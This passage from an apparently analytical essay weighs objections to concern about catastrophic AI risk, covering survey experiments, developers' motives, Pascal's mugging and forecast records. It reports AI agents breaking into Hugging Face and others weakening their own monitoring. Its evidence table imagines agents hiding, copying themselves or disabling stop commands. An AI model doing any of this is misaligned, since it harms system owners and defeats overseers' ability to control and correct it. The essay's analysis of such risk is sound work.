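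*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the last step of this argument, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and a plan of analysis published beforehand. Participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about its present harms, or about its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

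*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes this result and declares that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the participants read only a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, so the result may not hold for years of news coverage. The experiments also did not measure what legislators or funders do. Someone can be very concerned about both bias and extinction, but a parliament cannot spend the same afternoon on both, and a research council cannot award the same grant twice. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

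Narayanan and Kapoor have a better version of the objection, which the survey does not answer. They point out that a safeguard against one danger can make another worse. If governments let only a handful of companies build powerful AI, a rogue system may be easier to prevent, but those companies will have more power over everyone else. This is a serious argument against strict licensing. It has little bearing on incident reports or outside audits, which would also help people whose benefits claims a faulty system rejects.

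### What a motive can show

Critics often point out that warnings about AI are good for business. If a company announces that its product may soon be too powerful to control, investors may take this mainly as a sign that the product is powerful. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that self-serving hype about such incidents steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Large companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

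In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, makes a related complaint about people outside the companies. He thinks their warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He grants that most of them meant well. If he is right, they should have chosen their words or their allies differently, but that would not make their warnings false.

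A developer's warning about its own model is weaker evidence if the developer benefits from giving it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then says that it is. If the developer would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, because the publicity is useful either way, you should raise your estimate only to about 11%. If the warning came from someone who would also give it 90% of the time when it was true, but only 10% of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate to 50%. Self-interest can therefore make a warning almost uninformative, but it doesn't make the warning evidence that the model is safe.

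It also affects only the testimony. Hugging Face found the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so the evidence for the attack does not depend on OpenAI's word. Admitting responsibility has also hurt OpenAI, since California is now suing it.

People who play down the danger also have interests. After the attack, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for security. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Comparing each side's motives is unlikely to settle much. Motives matter most when only a company can see the evidence, as with an unreleased model, and the obvious remedy is to let others examine that evidence.

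### Pascal's mugging

A last objection is that the concern relies on reasoning that could justify anything, because even a tiny chance of a large enough loss seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story called Pascal's mugging, developing an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with far more money than it contains. Suppose the wallet holds $10 and Pascal sees a one-in-a-million chance that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises $20 million, the expected return on handing over the wallet is $20. If Pascal lowers his estimate to one in a billion, the mugger can promise $20 billion, and the expected return is still $20. As long as Pascal cares only about the expected return, anyone can get his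 wallet by promising a large enough sum.

The mugger's argument has two flaws. Only his own promise supports the small probability, and that probability stays the same as the promise grows. A sensible Pascal would trust the mugger less the more the mugger offered. If his trust fell as fast as the offer rose, a bigger promise would gain the mugger nothing. Pascal might also notice that he has just as much reason to imagine a stranger who rewards people for keeping their wallets.

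Some arguments about AI do have this form. Narayanan and Kapoor describe people who count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live, and who therefore put preventing it before everything else, however unlikely it is. Someone who wanted to halt AI over a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would be making the mugger's argument. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, that chance amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death. A chance of one in 10,000 amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which a government could reasonably take seriously without considering future generations.

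The Pascal's mugging objection applies only if the chance of catastrophe is tiny, however large the loss would be. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about one chance in 260, and astronomers were right to track an asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the figures for AI, unlike the asteroid's, have no basis and could be thousands of times too high, which repeats their first objection. That objection is strongest against someone whose only argument is that nobody can rule out a 1% chance. Such a person needs some evidence that the chance is not tiny, and the behaviour of real agents is more likely to provide it than the size of the catastrophe.

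### What the record of forecasts shows

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI's progress and found that most were too low. If people who warn about AI were always exaggerating, their forecasts should have been too high. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium problems. AI agents solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and a computer has checked the proof.

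Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2024 that anyone who insisted on using estimates of extinction risk should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. If the superforecasters gave a low risk partly because they expected slow progress, their estimate now looks less reassuring.

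But the forecasts Todd scored were about test results, revenue and use, not harm. He also notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says that people who predicted AI would improve very quickly have been right, which makes it more puzzling that it has not yet transformed the world, as many of them also predicted it would.

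Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. He now calls this "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He was roughly right that AI would learn to read scans, but he misjudged how this would affect radiologists' jobs. Cheaper readings led hospitals to order more of them, and Hinton had based his view of the whole profession on one former student, who disliked people and only interpreted scans.

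For a catastrophe to happen, a capable AI system would also have to act against people's wishes, its supervisors would have to fail to stop it, and the damage would have to be permanent. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave a 50% chance that sufficiently capable AI would exist by 2030, and a 4% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. Her overall estimate of catastrophe was 2%. If she is now certain that such AI will exist by 2030, her estimate rises to 4%, and a record score on a mathematics test cannot raise it further. The faster progress matters more for timing, because a safeguard that takes five years to build may no longer be ready before such AI arrives.

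### What would count for and against the concern

Better evidence would come from watching the later steps.

| What to watch | Would strengthen the concern | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents doing ordinary work with normal safeguards | They repeatedly break into systems or exceed their permissions | Outside evaluators search thoroughly and find that this becomes rarer as models improve |
| Agents that people try to stop | One hides, copies itself or disables the stop command in order to keep running | They stop reliably, even in tests that they do not recognise as tests |
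| Monitoring | Outsiders discover serious misconduct that a developer's monitors missed for months | Monitors quickly catch misconduct that testers have planted, including by the most capable models |
| Judging complex work | People with AI assistance become worse at telling good work from bad as models improve | Their accuracy keeps up |
| AI companies | They drop safeguards when a rival gets ahead | They keep them, and serious incidents decline |

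Some of this evidence already exists. The cases that Anthropic found months late and the two agents that weakened their own monitoring in October belong in the middle column, though none of those agents is known to have been trying to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts belongs in the right column, but Anthropic's own model did much of the searching.

A few years without an AI takeover would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one person gives a 30% chance of a takeover within three years and another gives 0.1%. If none happens, the first had given that outcome a 70% chance and the second 99.9%, so the result favours the second by only about 1.4 to 1. Several close calls, or several years in which evaluators looked hard for them and found none, would show much faster which estimate was better. Another record on a mathematics test would hardly help, because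 Narayanan and Kapoor, like Christiano, expect AI to become more capable.
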